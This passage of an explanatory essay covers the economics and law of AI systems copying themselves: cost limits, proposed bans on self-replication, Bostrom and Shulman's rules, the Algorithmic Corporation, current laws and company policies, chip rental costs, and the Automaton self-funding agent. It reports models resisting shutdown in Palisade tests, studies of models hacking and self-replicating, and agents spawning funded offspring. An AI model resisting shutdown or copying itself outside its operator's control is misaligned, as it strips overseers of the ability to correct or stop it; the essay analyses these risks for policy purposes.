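Competition may also weaken the threat of running out of money. Hanson describes a gamble in which a new copy might earn a great deal but will probably go broke and lose its hardware. Many people would refuse because they would see the likely outcome as a death. He expects competition to favor minds that take the gamble. The AI Rights Institute wants the fear of losing compute to keep AI systems honest, but that fear would have little effect on a system that sees a shutdown as a minor loss.

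Employers might instead favor obedient minds. A 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em* asks why most ems wouldn't be copies of the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve their employers without complaint. That outcome seems likely where customers or owners decide which minds to copy. Hanson's selection for willingness to copy matters more where copies spend their own earnings on making more copies. Obedience would not make the copies safe in either case, because an obedient copy is just as useful to a fraudster.

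### Whether a moving limit leaves enough time

Defenders of the cost limit can reply that a moving limit still slows growth, and that governments and companies can use the delay to prepare. The formula for $N^*$ gives a rough estimate of the delay. If running a copy always costs twice as much as it otherwise would, the population lags by the time it takes costs to halve, whatever the elasticity. If costs halve every year, the lag is one year, and a tenfold increase in cost makes it a little over three years. The later section on costs covers how fast prices have fallen.

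Some of the growth would also be visible in advance, because new copies need hardware, and large orders for chips and electricity are hard to hide. Hanson adds that employers absorb new workers slowly, because workers learn much of the job by watching and working with colleagues. He also warns that a ban on copying could make the eventual change more sudden, since hardware would keep improving in the meantime. A limit that loosens gradually as prices fall avoids much of that danger.

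The delay is more useful when growth is slower. In Shiller's median projection, the number of digital minds doubles about every ten or eleven months between 2030 and 2035, then about every four years between 2035 and 2040. If a law took three years to pass, the population would grow to about 11 times its starting size in the earlier period, but only 1.6 times in the later one. If numbers doubled every few weeks, as output does in *The Age of Em*, the law would come far too late.

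Growth could also come in jumps. A more efficient way of running a model can cut the cost of a copy on chips that companies already own, so the number of copies could rise without the advance warning that building a new factory would provide. Shiller thinks the number of digital minds could rise faster than institutions usually adapt. A cost limit could still be useful as costs fall, since even a year's delay could be valuable. But somebody has to use that year to prepare other controls, such as the legal limits on reproduction that Shulman and Bostrom think might be acceptable for digital minds.

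## The case for legal limits on copying

Supporters of legal limits argue that a cost limit lets some harmful copies through. The fraudulent copy in the earlier example cost $20 a day to run and took $60 a day from its victims. A price rise big enough to stop it would also stop every honest copy that earned less than $60 a day. A law can forbid the fraud while still allowing honest copies such as the translators. It can also apply before anyone gets hurt and make a particular person pay for the damage.

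### What a law adds to a price

The simplest legal tool is a penalty, which changes the break-even condition. Suppose the fraudster's owner has to hand back the $60 whenever the police catch the copy, and that they catch it on a share $p$ of days. The owner's average daily surplus is then

$$60 - 20 - 60p$$

which stays positive until $p$ reaches two thirds. If the owner has to pay back twice what the copy took, catching it on a third of days is enough. The honest translator pays nothing in either case.

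Penalties work less well against rare disasters. Suppose a copy costs $7,300 a year to run and has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. That averages $1 million of damage a year. If the owner has only $100,000, a court can't collect more than that, so the risk of a lawsuit costs the owner an average of $10 a year. Neither the price of compute nor the penalty gives the owner much reason to switch the copy off. To prevent the disaster, a government has to require tests, a licence or insurance before the copy runs, or ban it.

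A regulator that acts early has to rely on forecasts, so it will stop some copies that would never have hurt anyone. This is easier to justify when the aim is to prevent an attack on a power grid than when it is to prevent spam.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the copies act on their own. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems don't currently treat AI software as a legal actor, so liability usually falls on developers, deployers or operators. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case over a teenager's suicide go ahead against a chatbot's developers. But an agent that has copied itself and changed its methods over several months may behave very differently from the program someone released, and a court may struggle to trace any harm it causes back to that person.

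### Bans on self-replication

The most direct legal control is a ban on copying. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together scientists from China and the West, proposed one at a meeting in Beijing in March 2024. One of the red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so an AI couldn't get around it by building a slightly different successor.

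The Beijing rule covers what a system can do, so a model that could copy itself would break the rule even if it never tried. The World Economic Forum (2025) instead gives "engaging in unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a red line, which an AI crosses only by copying itself without authorization.

Developers can test a model for the ability to self-replicate before they release it. But self-replication draws on ordinary computing skills, such as renting a server, moving files and installing software, so a strict rule against the ability might rule out many useful agents. A rule against the act of self-replication allows those agents, but a regulator may not discover a violation until the new copy is running.

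A ban also has to define a copy. Arbel and colleagues cite Moonshot's claim that its Kimi K2.5 model can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. If those sub-agents are sessions on hardware the provider already runs, no new running copy exists, and a ban that covered them would outlaw an ordinary product. The word "assistance" causes a similar problem. A developer who tells an agent to start another copy whenever it gets busy has approved the copying but hasn't helped with it. A workable law would probably have to focus on copies an agent sets up outside its operator's control.

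The scientists also proposed ways to apply their red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability, so they could restrict the distribution and operation of dangerous models. Countries would open their markets only to developers from places with adequate rules, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, calls for developers to show this to their national authorities.

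An earlier statement by Chinese and Western scientists, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, recommends shutting a system down immediately after a violation, "including all copies". Governments would have to keep the ability to do this ready in advance. That seems feasible for a model that runs only in its developer's data centres, but nobody has a list of the stored copies of an open-weight model.

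None of these statements is legally binding. The scientists took the Beijing proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads the next day. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account of the meeting, reports that the officials were enthusiastic.

### Rules on creating digital minds

A ban on self-replication would still leave a company free to make a billion copies on purpose. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively suggest rules for that case, without fully endorsing them. They are mainly concerned with digital minds that have interests, and think fast, cheap copying would break institutions that depend on people reproducing slowly.

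Voting is their clearest example. If digital minds could vote and someone could mass-produce minds that reliably supported one cause, a society would have to restrict the creation of such minds or give up "one person, one vote." Cost would offer little protection, because at the hypothetical price of $20 a day, running a million extra voters on election day would cost $20 million.

A social safety net has a similar weakness, because a basic income would subsidize every copy. If it paid $25 a day and a copy cost $20 a day to run, even a copy with no work would have $5 left over. The number of copies would then keep growing until the government changed the benefit or ran out of money. If the number of human and AI recipients sharing a fixed budget doubled every ten months, each would get one sixty-fourth as much after five years. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that a universal benefit would require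 limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas the problem would take far longer to appear with humans alone.

Proponents of legal limits also want rules to protect the new minds themselves. Human parents usually care about their children, but a company that creates minds for profit might not. Requiring a mind's consent may not protect it enough, because an unusually compliant mind could agree to bad conditions and then copy itself into a large, exploited workforce. These risks are a reason to regulate copying even when every copy is profitable and harms nobody else.

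Punishing violations would be awkward. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass-replication might get less political power than similar minds, which would remove one reason to make them but would penalize the copies for something their creator did. The threat of punishment might also fail to deter a group whose members would sacrifice themselves for a shared goal, so Bostrom and Shulman suggest aiming the penalty at that goal or at whoever created the group.

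Their most intrusive proposal is for society to govern what happens on any hardware that could run a digital mind, including by monitoring privately owned computers. Otherwise, an owner could secretly copy or mistreat minds. To protect privacy, a digital inspector could examine the whole machine, report only whether a crime is taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. Everyone could check the inspector's source code. No such inspector exists, and a government with access to every powerful computer could abuse that access.

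Much of this depends on AI systems having votes, benefits or welfare, so it gives little reason to limit copies of today's models. Bostrom and Shulman also make a security argument that doesn't depend on those conditions. They think governments may need to regulate the creation of AIs with dangerous goals until law enforcement can defend against them. They add that without regulation, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run could determine the future, regardless of what governments and voters want.

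### Controls on weights and compute

A government can regulate who holds a model's weights instead of regulating copying itself. A licence could require the holder to guard the weights against theft and not pass them on. This limits how many parties can run the model, but not how many copies each party runs, unless the licence also caps that number. Licensing works only while the weights are secret.

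The United States briefly adopted a rule of this kind. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations to most countries. The rule exempted open-weight models and would not have limited how many copies a company could run within the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies were due to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

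Controls on compute affect running copies more directly. Export controls on chips, which the United States has used against China since 2022, limit how much suitable hardware a country can buy. A domestic regulator could cap the chips available to one operator. If a model needs eight chips per copy, a cap of 800 chips allows 100 running copies. A smaller version of the model that needs only four chips would allow 200, so a chip cap, like a cost limit, loosens as the technology improves. A chip cap also does little to limit the number of sessions.

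Governments can also put duties on companies that rent out compute. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. A customer who passes such a check could still be running a dangerous copy, because the check only establishes who is paying. Qu and colleagues suggest also monitoring for unusual patterns of automated renting, which could reveal an agent setting up copies of itself. They also suggest making fully automated participation more costly and requiring proof of a human's involvement in sensitive transactions.

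A government could also make suppliers liable for damage, giving them a reason to check their customers without a regulator specifying how. If suppliers were liable for everything a customer does, they would probably turn away small or unfamiliar customers, including honest ones. Suppliers can more easily predict and insure against liability that applies only when they fail to make a required check. Arbel and colleagues suggest a version of this narrower liability as part of a larger proposal.

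### The Algorithmic Corporation

That proposal is a new kind of legal entity, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Arbel and colleagues designed it for cases like the one in their story of the household assistant and its seventeen copies. In the story, FBI agents arrive three months after the assistant speeds up the internet connection, because the home network has been using a defense contractor's connection without permission. The assistant had brought in AIs from several companies, some of which no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the connection.

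The investigators have to find out which human was responsible for that AI. Arbel and colleagues call this link to a human "thin" identity. They think the law also needs "thick" identity, a way to tell one AI agent from another, because an owner can't foresee or supervise everything an agent does. They compare an AI agent to an employee who commits a murder at work. The employer may sometimes share the blame, but the law would deter very little if it could punish only the employer.

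Arbel and colleagues use identical twins to explain why thick identity matters. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment won't change Betty's behavior. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing either one alone won't work, and the law has to treat them as a unit. Copies of an AI could be like either pair. In tests by Palisade Research, which they cite, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told in their instructions that the computer held their only copy. Some models might treat other copies as a continuation of themselves, but they might also have been reacting to more dramatic wording.

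An A-corp could own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. The proposal solves thin identity by recording each A-corp's human owners in a public registry. The AI manager would hold a secret digital key, and the law would recognize an action as the A-corp's only if it was signed with that key or a more limited one. The manager could, for instance, let one copy inspect network settings and another spend up to $100. A bank could check the signature against the registry in a fraction of a second, without knowing how many AIs were involved.

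The solution to thick identity depends on the A-corp owning the compute. An AI can't pursue any goal without compute, so a manager has a strong reason not to share control with an AI that would use the compute for other goals. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first controls the A-corp, it might let the second find a taxi to the airport but not buy plane tickets. Managers who choose badly will waste the A-corp's money until it can't pay for compute. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like single agents with consistent goals, so a court could deter them by taking their assets. The managers would work out which AIs share which goals to protect their own compute, so nobody else would have to.

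A-corps would also discourage uncontrolled copying. An A-corp with $1,000 a day to spend can run 50 copies at $20 a day each, and every copy it adds leaves less for the others. A copy that left the A-corp with only its weights could not legally own anything or sign a contract. Arbel and colleagues compare such a copy to DNA in a test tube, which does nothing on its own. They expect suppliers to prefer customers with an A-corp, because suppliers could sue an A-corp that didn't pay.

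Proponents of A-corps don't expect enough people to adopt them voluntarily. Someone hit by an AI-driven car can't choose which AI to deal with, and some sellers would rather not know who their customers are. So proponents want the law to require AI agents to register before taking significant public actions, and to require businesses to check the registration. Businesses that failed to check could share liability for the harm. A milder version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

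The A-corp assigns responsibility but does not cap the number of copies. Copies must pay for their compute, and the market determines how many run, so a profitable A-corp could keep buying compute and running more. Competition would remove badly organized A-corps, but a well-organized fraud might last until a court caught it.

Limited liability creates another gap, because owners would normally lose no more than they had invested. An A-corp with $100,000 would therefore have the same weak incentive as the owner in the disaster example. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or hides fraud, and that the law could make owners' liability unlimited if necessary. Qu and colleagues, who discuss legal status for self-funding agents more generally, worry that full legal personhood would let people shift blame onto an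 agent. They would rather let courts freeze the agent's funds, possibly require insurance or a bond, and keep some liability for anyone who helped deploy the agent or profited from it.

The human owners could also undermine the incentives. Arbel and colleagues concede that an owner might take all the A-corp's money as dividends and close it down. An AI that expected this would have less reason to protect the assets. Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners of successful A-corps may choose to leave the AIs some resources to pursue their own goals, as a kind of salary, but the proposal doesn't guarantee this.

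Legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, saying they would be useful mainly for crime. A-corps would be harder to misuse than anonymous companies because a public register would list their owners. The nearest existing models are laws in Wyoming and Tennessee that recognize organizations whose members govern them through software.

### What the law requires in late 2026

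The main AI laws in the European Union, the United States and China regulate how developers manage risk but don't limit how many copies anyone may run. The EU AI Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring, but not self-replication. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Recital 110, in the explanatory part of the Act, mentions models copying themselves as a risk to consider.

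Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for these models to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to assess the risk of humans losing control of a model, and the code includes self-replication among the capabilities relevant to such risks. A developer that judged the remaining risk acceptable could still release a model able to copy itself.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. As Arbel and colleagues point out, these include a model escaping the control of its developer or user. The law covers only escapes that could contribute to mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so it doesn't generally ban unauthorized copies. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Arbel and colleagues object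 that the law doesn't explain how to attribute an escape when one model has millions of instances. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will impose similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents.

China's 2023 measures on generative AI deal mainly with content and services offered to the public. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. An AI safety framework from a national standards committee mentions self-replication as a possible future risk, but it is guidance rather than binding law.

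None of these rules caps the number of running copies or bans self-replication itself. Older laws forbid some ways of copying. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, for example, makes it a crime for a person to break into someone else's computer to install a copy of a program, whether it is an AI or an ordinary virus. But an agent that rents a server with its own money and installs open weights there may not break any of these laws, even if no human approved the copy, a gap the Beijing proposal would close.

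### Company policies on replication

AI companies have also set their own rules, which have moved away from treating replication as a reason to hold back a model. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, summarize the changes at Anthropic and OpenAI up to May 2026. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards a model needs as its abilities grow. At first, a model's ability to replicate autonomously required a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3. Version 2.0, in 2024, made replication a "checkpoint", which did not by itself require those safeguards. Version 3.0, in 2026, removed replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds.

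OpenAI similarly moved autonomous replication from the "tracked" category to the "research" category in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. As a result, the ability no longer delays a release.

The changes don't prove that either company considers replication harmless. A company could reasonably decide that another ability gives a better warning of danger, and a model that can copy itself may still face restrictions because of its hacking skills. But the policies are voluntary, so both companies were able to change them on their own authority. The policies also don't bind other developers, or anyone who runs another company's open-weight model.

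## What a running copy costs and how fast the cost changes

The examples so far have used an invented cost of $20 a day for each copy. In late 2026, renting hardware for a small model can cost as little as $7 a day, while hardware for a large model costs more than $1,000 a day. Most of the money goes on chips, and the number of chips depends mainly on how much memory the model needs.

### Memory and chips

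Weights are made up of parameters, the individual numbers in the file. A running copy needs enough memory for all of them, plus working memory for its sessions:

$$M = Pb + nS$$

Here $P$ is the number of parameters in billions, $b$ is the number of bytes per parameter, $n$ is the number of sessions, and $S$ is the number of gigabytes each session needs. The result $M$ is in gigabytes.

A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB for its weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. That fits on one 80 GB chip and leaves up to 26 GB for sessions. Air and colleagues ran a model of this size on a single A100, an Nvidia chip that is now six years old. They also ran a 122-billion-parameter model on two 80 GB H100s, the generation after the A100. Its weights would need 244 GB at 16 bits, so they must have used a version with parameters rounded to fewer bits, which usually reduces accuracy slightly.

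A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, roughly the size of Kimi K2, needs 1,050 GB of memory for its weights even at 8 bits per parameter. A server with eight 141 GB H200 chips has 1,128 GB, which leaves 78 GB for sessions. At 4 bits, the weights would fit on four chips.

Some open-weight models are larger still. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a set of hardware tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, doesn't fit on one server of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights alone take 1,400 GB. Anyone hosting the model on these chips has to split it across several servers with fast links between them, which is harder to arrange than renting one machine.

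### What the chips cost to rent

The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices on 1 October 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists the new hourly rates as $4.50 for an H100, $5.40 for an H200, $8.50 for a B200 and $9.50 for a B300. The table applies these rates to copies that run all year.

| Model | Chips | Per hour | Per day | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
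| 27 billion parameters, 16 bits | One H100 | $4.50 | $108 | $39,420 |
| 1.05 trillion parameters, 8 bits | Eight H200s | $43.20 | $1,037 | $378,432 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 1.6 trillion parameters | Eight B300s | $76.00 | $1,824 | $665,760 |

Other suppliers charge less. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, cites a market rate of nearly $3 an hour for an H100 in August. At that rate, the small copy would cost about $26,000 a year.

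SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* reports that a buyer in China wanted H200 servers in September for less than 134,000 yuan each per month, and that a supplier thought this workable. That is about $3.30 per chip-hour, assuming seven yuan to the dollar. A Beijing buyer's bid for H100 servers in SMM's *H100 rental bidding at 88,000, H20 96G annual lease at 43,000* works out at about $2.20. These customers wanted several whole servers, so a small operator who needs one chip for a week may not get the same price.

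The cheapest option is a gaming card. In September, SMM recorded a price of 1.92 yuan (about 27 cents) an hour for Nvidia's 4090, which has 24 GB of memory. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on it at 4 bits, since the weights take 13.5 GB. Running the card costs about $2,400 a year, a sixteenth of the Nebius price for an H100, but it is slower and has room for far fewer sessions.

Buying hardware makes sense only for long-term use. In the same SMM report, one seller asks 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server, equal to 40 months' rent at the highest rate listed. SMM cautions that a single quote can't establish a market price.

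### The cost of a session

When many sessions share the hardware, each one costs very little. Quilici and colleagues replayed recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one configuration, eight B300s handled 384 sessions at once. At the Nebius price, each session costs about 20 cents an hour, or $1,734 a year. Eight B200s handled 196 sessions, each costing about 35 cents an hour.

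The B300 has only 50% more memory than the B200, but it held about twice as many sessions because the weights take up the same space on both. If $G$ is the memory of the B200 server and $W$ the memory for the weights, the free space doubles when

$$1.5G - W = 2(G - W)$$

which is true when the weights fill half of the smaller server. In both tests the free space came to about 112,000 tokens per session. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes the general problem: a server for AI agents can run out of memory while its processors and memory links still have capacity to spare.

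Sharing also slows each session. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) therefore sets minimum speeds and counts how many agents a system can serve at each. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the minimums range from 20 to 180 tokens a second. An operator who wants faster replies can run fewer sessions at once, so each one costs more.

Only an operator running hundreds of tasks at once gets the 20-cent price. With ten sessions on the same server, each costs $7.60 an hour, and an agent that rents the server for a single session pays the full $76.

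### Comparison with a worker's pay

Suppose a skilled worker earns $100,000 a year for 2,000 hours of work, or $50 an hour, excluding benefits and office costs. The copy on eight H200s costs nearly four times that salary per year. If it runs one session and is used only during office hours, each useful hour costs $189. Running four sessions at once lowers the cost to about $47 per useful hour, just below the worker's pay. The small copy on one H100 costs about $20 per useful hour even with a single session.

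An hour of a session may produce more or less than an hour of human work, so comparing costs by task is more useful. According to Redwood Research, an AI safety group, frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as a person on tasks of the length they complete half the time. For a task that takes a person four hours, that is $6 instead of $200. If the 3% covers a single attempt, each success costs $12 on average, plus the cost of checking which attempts failed.

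The choice of model can affect the cost more than any of these assumptions. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), which compares agents that work with data, reports an average cost per task of $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM, a Chinese open-weight model. Both figures use list prices from October 2026 and don't adjust for answer quality. An agent needs much less money to run if GLM can do its work well enough.

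### How fast prices have fallen

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate range from 40% a year to 50-fold a year. The highest estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach each of several fixed test scores. Between April 2023 and March 2025, these prices fell by a median of 50-fold a year, with individual rates ranging from 9-fold to 900-fold.

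Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks by multiplying the price per token by the number of tokens each model used. Among the models with the best scores for their price, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates that the list price of a model with constant capability fell by about 40% a year. The estimate comes from a price index like those economists use for computers, and it covers all the models on sale rather than just the cheapest.

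| Estimate | What it measures | Period | What $100 becomes after a year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token of the cheapest model with a given score | April 2023 to March 2025 | $2 | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of completing tasks | Since 2023 | About $8 | About 3 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | $10 to $20 | 4 to 5 months |
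| Zhu | List price per token across the market, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | About $60 | About 16 months |

Doubling the cost of a copy would delay growth by one halving time, which is about two months at the fastest rate in the table and well over a year at the slowest.

### Why the estimates differ

Gundlach and colleagues say their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's earlier one partly because Epoch AI measured price per token rather than per task. Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, can have a lower price per token and still cost more per task. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. Gundlach and colleagues' data also start a year later, which leaves out what may have been unusually fast early progress, and include nearly ten times as many models for each benchmark.

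The measured fall in prices also depends on which models are counted. Suppose a new model matches last year's best for a tenth of the price. The lowest price for that capability falls by 90% at once, but the old model may stay on sale at its old price, so the market average falls by less. Zhu found that the list prices of existing models fell by only about 7% a year. Most of the index's decline came in a few steps, when developers released cheap new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano, and it didn't fall at all between January and July 2026.

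Even the lowest prices in Zhu's data fell more slowly than the other estimates suggest. Among models above the median capability of January 2025, the lowest price per token fell by about 37% a year, so prices may have fallen more slowly in the recent period. The index's yearly fall also ranges from 29% to 59% depending on how it measures capability, including the treatment of measurement error and whether it counts six benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data.

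Zhu found no clear fall in the price per completed task, but the evidence for this is weak. Zhu used token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 for earlier months as well. The counts cover only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as offering the best results for their cost, so they can't be used to test Epoch AI's newer estimate that the cost of completing tasks falls 13-fold each year.

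Frontier models have become more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best models on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models got bigger and reasoned for longer. They cite a test in which OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task. However, matching last year's best results now costs much less than it did last year.

New capabilities get cheaper faster than old ones. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the cost of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest. An agent that needs only modest skills may therefore not get much cheaper to run.

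### What this means for a self-hosted copy

Some price cuts in these figures don't lower the cost of running a self-hosted copy on rented chips, because providers sometimes cut prices by accepting smaller profits. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove this effect by looking only at open-weight models, where competition keeps profits low. After they also adjusted for falling hardware prices, a 3-fold yearly improvement remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

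That figure and recent chip rents give a rough estimate of how the cost of self-hosting is changing. If better models cut the chip time needed for a job to a third over a year, but rent rises by 50%, the cost of the job falls by half. The estimate is uncertain because the threefold figure comes from 2024 and 2025, before rents rose.

The saving comes from switching to a newer model. An operator who keeps the same weights saves money only if chips get cheaper or serving software improves. Renting an H100 cost just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and nearly $3 in August, so the yearly rent for a 27-billion-parameter copy rose from about $17,000 to $26,000, even as better models of that size came out.

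### Why chips have become more expensive

Rents for Nvidia's other chips have also risen. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published figures in October 2026. News reports of them disagree on the size of the increases, but the two cited here both show H200 rents more than doubling since January. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases of 160% for the H200 and 35% for the H100, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), another iXBT article, gives 143% and 54%.

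Demand for tokens seems to be growing faster than supply. Epoch AI estimates that demand at current prices grows about tenfold a year, though its estimate of total demand ranges from 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. The supply figures are firmer. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

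High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that holds a model's weights, accounts for 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight models. A memory shortage would therefore restrict the most capable agents much more than the cheapest ones.

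Electricity adds little to the bill directly. If a server with eight H200s draws 10 kilowatts and power costs 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $1.20 an hour, less than 3% of the rent. But a data centre can't run chips without enough power. Quilici and colleagues describe power as harder for AI companies to get than money. Chicago Booth's *How Many Questions Can the World Afford to Ask AI?* attributes the present shortage to a lack of chips and data centres rather than electricity. Both could be right, since a country can have enough electricity overall and still be slow to connect new data centres to the grid.

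Rents could also fall quickly. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. If demand weakened, owners who had already paid for their chips would do better to rent them out cheaply than to switch them off. In early 2026, rents for the H100 and B200 dropped about 23% below their January level before they started to rise.

### Longer tasks

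Agents are also doing longer tasks, which use more compute. The coding sessions in Artificial Analysis's tests run for up to 200 turns and can exceed 100,000 tokens. On each turn, the model processes the whole history again. If each turn adds 500 tokens, the model processes about 2.5 million input tokens over 100 turns and about 10 million over 200, so doubling the length of a session quadruples the input.

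Servers reduce this cost by storing intermediate results. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that at Kimi K3's list prices and the lowest reasoning setting, stored input made up 90% of the tokens but only 27% of the cost. New output was less than 4% of the tokens and more than half the cost. But the stored results take up memory. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens. If each session grew to 500,000 tokens, the server could hold 86 sessions instead of 384, and the cost of each would rise from 20 cents an hour to 88.

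Using several agents for one task raises the cost further. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, having agents coordinate multiplied the average cost of a task by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

AI can remain as competitive with people on longer tasks even though they cost more to run. Epoch AI points out that harder tasks often need more steps whatever the method. Redwood Research found that as models have improved, the cost of AI labor has not risen relative to what a person would charge for the same task. But the operator needs the money before the work is done, and an agent with small savings can afford fewer failures on long tasks than on short ones.

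### When a new capability becomes cheap to self-host

A new capability usually appears first in closed models, whose weights are secret, so self-hosters have to wait for an open-weight model to match it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly longer lag than in October 2025. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI put the lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

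The first open-weight models to match frontier performance are often too large to run cheaply. A model the size of Kimi K2 needs an eight-chip server that costs over $1,000 a day, and Kimi K3 needs more. Cheap self-hosting becomes possible only when a smaller model catches up. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

If these lags hold for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, an open-weight model would match its general abilities around January 2027 and its cyber skills in March or April. A model that runs on a consumer graphics card would match it by about September 2027. The hardware cost of running one copy could then drop from more than $1,000 a day to less than $10, though the cost per session would fall less because the card can serve far fewer people.

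These dates depend on developers continuing to release the weights of their best models. They are also based on benchmarks, and a small model that matches a large one on a test may still do worse at long, unfamiliar tasks. Agents that earn their own money need to do such tasks well, so they may have to pay for larger models for some time after a small one reaches the same score.

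## Whether copies can earn their own running costs

An AI agent's accounts could show that it covers its running costs if they listed what outside customers paid it and all its spending, including inference and servers, over months in which nobody added money. One profitable week may be luck, and the money in an agent's wallet may have come from the person who launched it. No such accounts have turned up for any AI agent, although one project set out to build agents that could produce them.

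### Conway's Automaton

In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen drew wide attention with Automaton, open-source software for running an agent that buys its own compute. An agent that cannot pay "stops existing," according to the project's GitHub page, Conway Research's *Automaton*.

When someone starts the program, it creates a wallet on the Ethereum blockchain and uses it to open an account with Conway Cloud, which sells servers and inference. The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies meant to hold a steady value against the dollar, and Conway doesn't ask for a human's identity. The person who launches the agent writes its opening instruction, and the program then runs in a loop. It sends a model the agent's balance and history, and the model chooses an action, such as running a command or registering a web address. The program carries out the action and sends the result back to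 the model.

The agent spends less as its balance falls. It starts on a frontier model, moves to a cheaper one when credit runs low, and then cuts inference to a minimum while it looks for income. It stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that does well can rent another virtual machine, fund a new wallet and write an opening instruction for its offspring.

An Automaton is a provider-hosted agent, so it doesn't have to rent idle chips. But *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site Bankless, points out that an always-on agent still pays for inference every time it checks for tasks, whether or not it finds any.

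Stopping an agent when its funds reach zero enforces the cost limit strictly, but those funds don't have to come from customers. The software includes a command for adding funds, so an agent can lose money for as long as its owner keeps paying.

Wen's own account suggests that a human paid for much of the early activity. In an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), he said that he was buying server credit $1,000 at a time, that the agents used it up within minutes, and that he had maxed out his credit cards. He also said that thousands of agents were running, but he based that number on how many were checking GitHub for updates, which an agent can do whether or not it makes a profit.

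Wen was vague about which strategies earned money. He said successful agents keep quiet, as human traders do. But a trader can publish profits without revealing the method, and so could an Automaton's owner. Blockchain payments are public, so anyone who knows the wallet's address can see what it received. They would still need to know who sent the money, because a transfer from the owner's second wallet looks just like a customer's payment.

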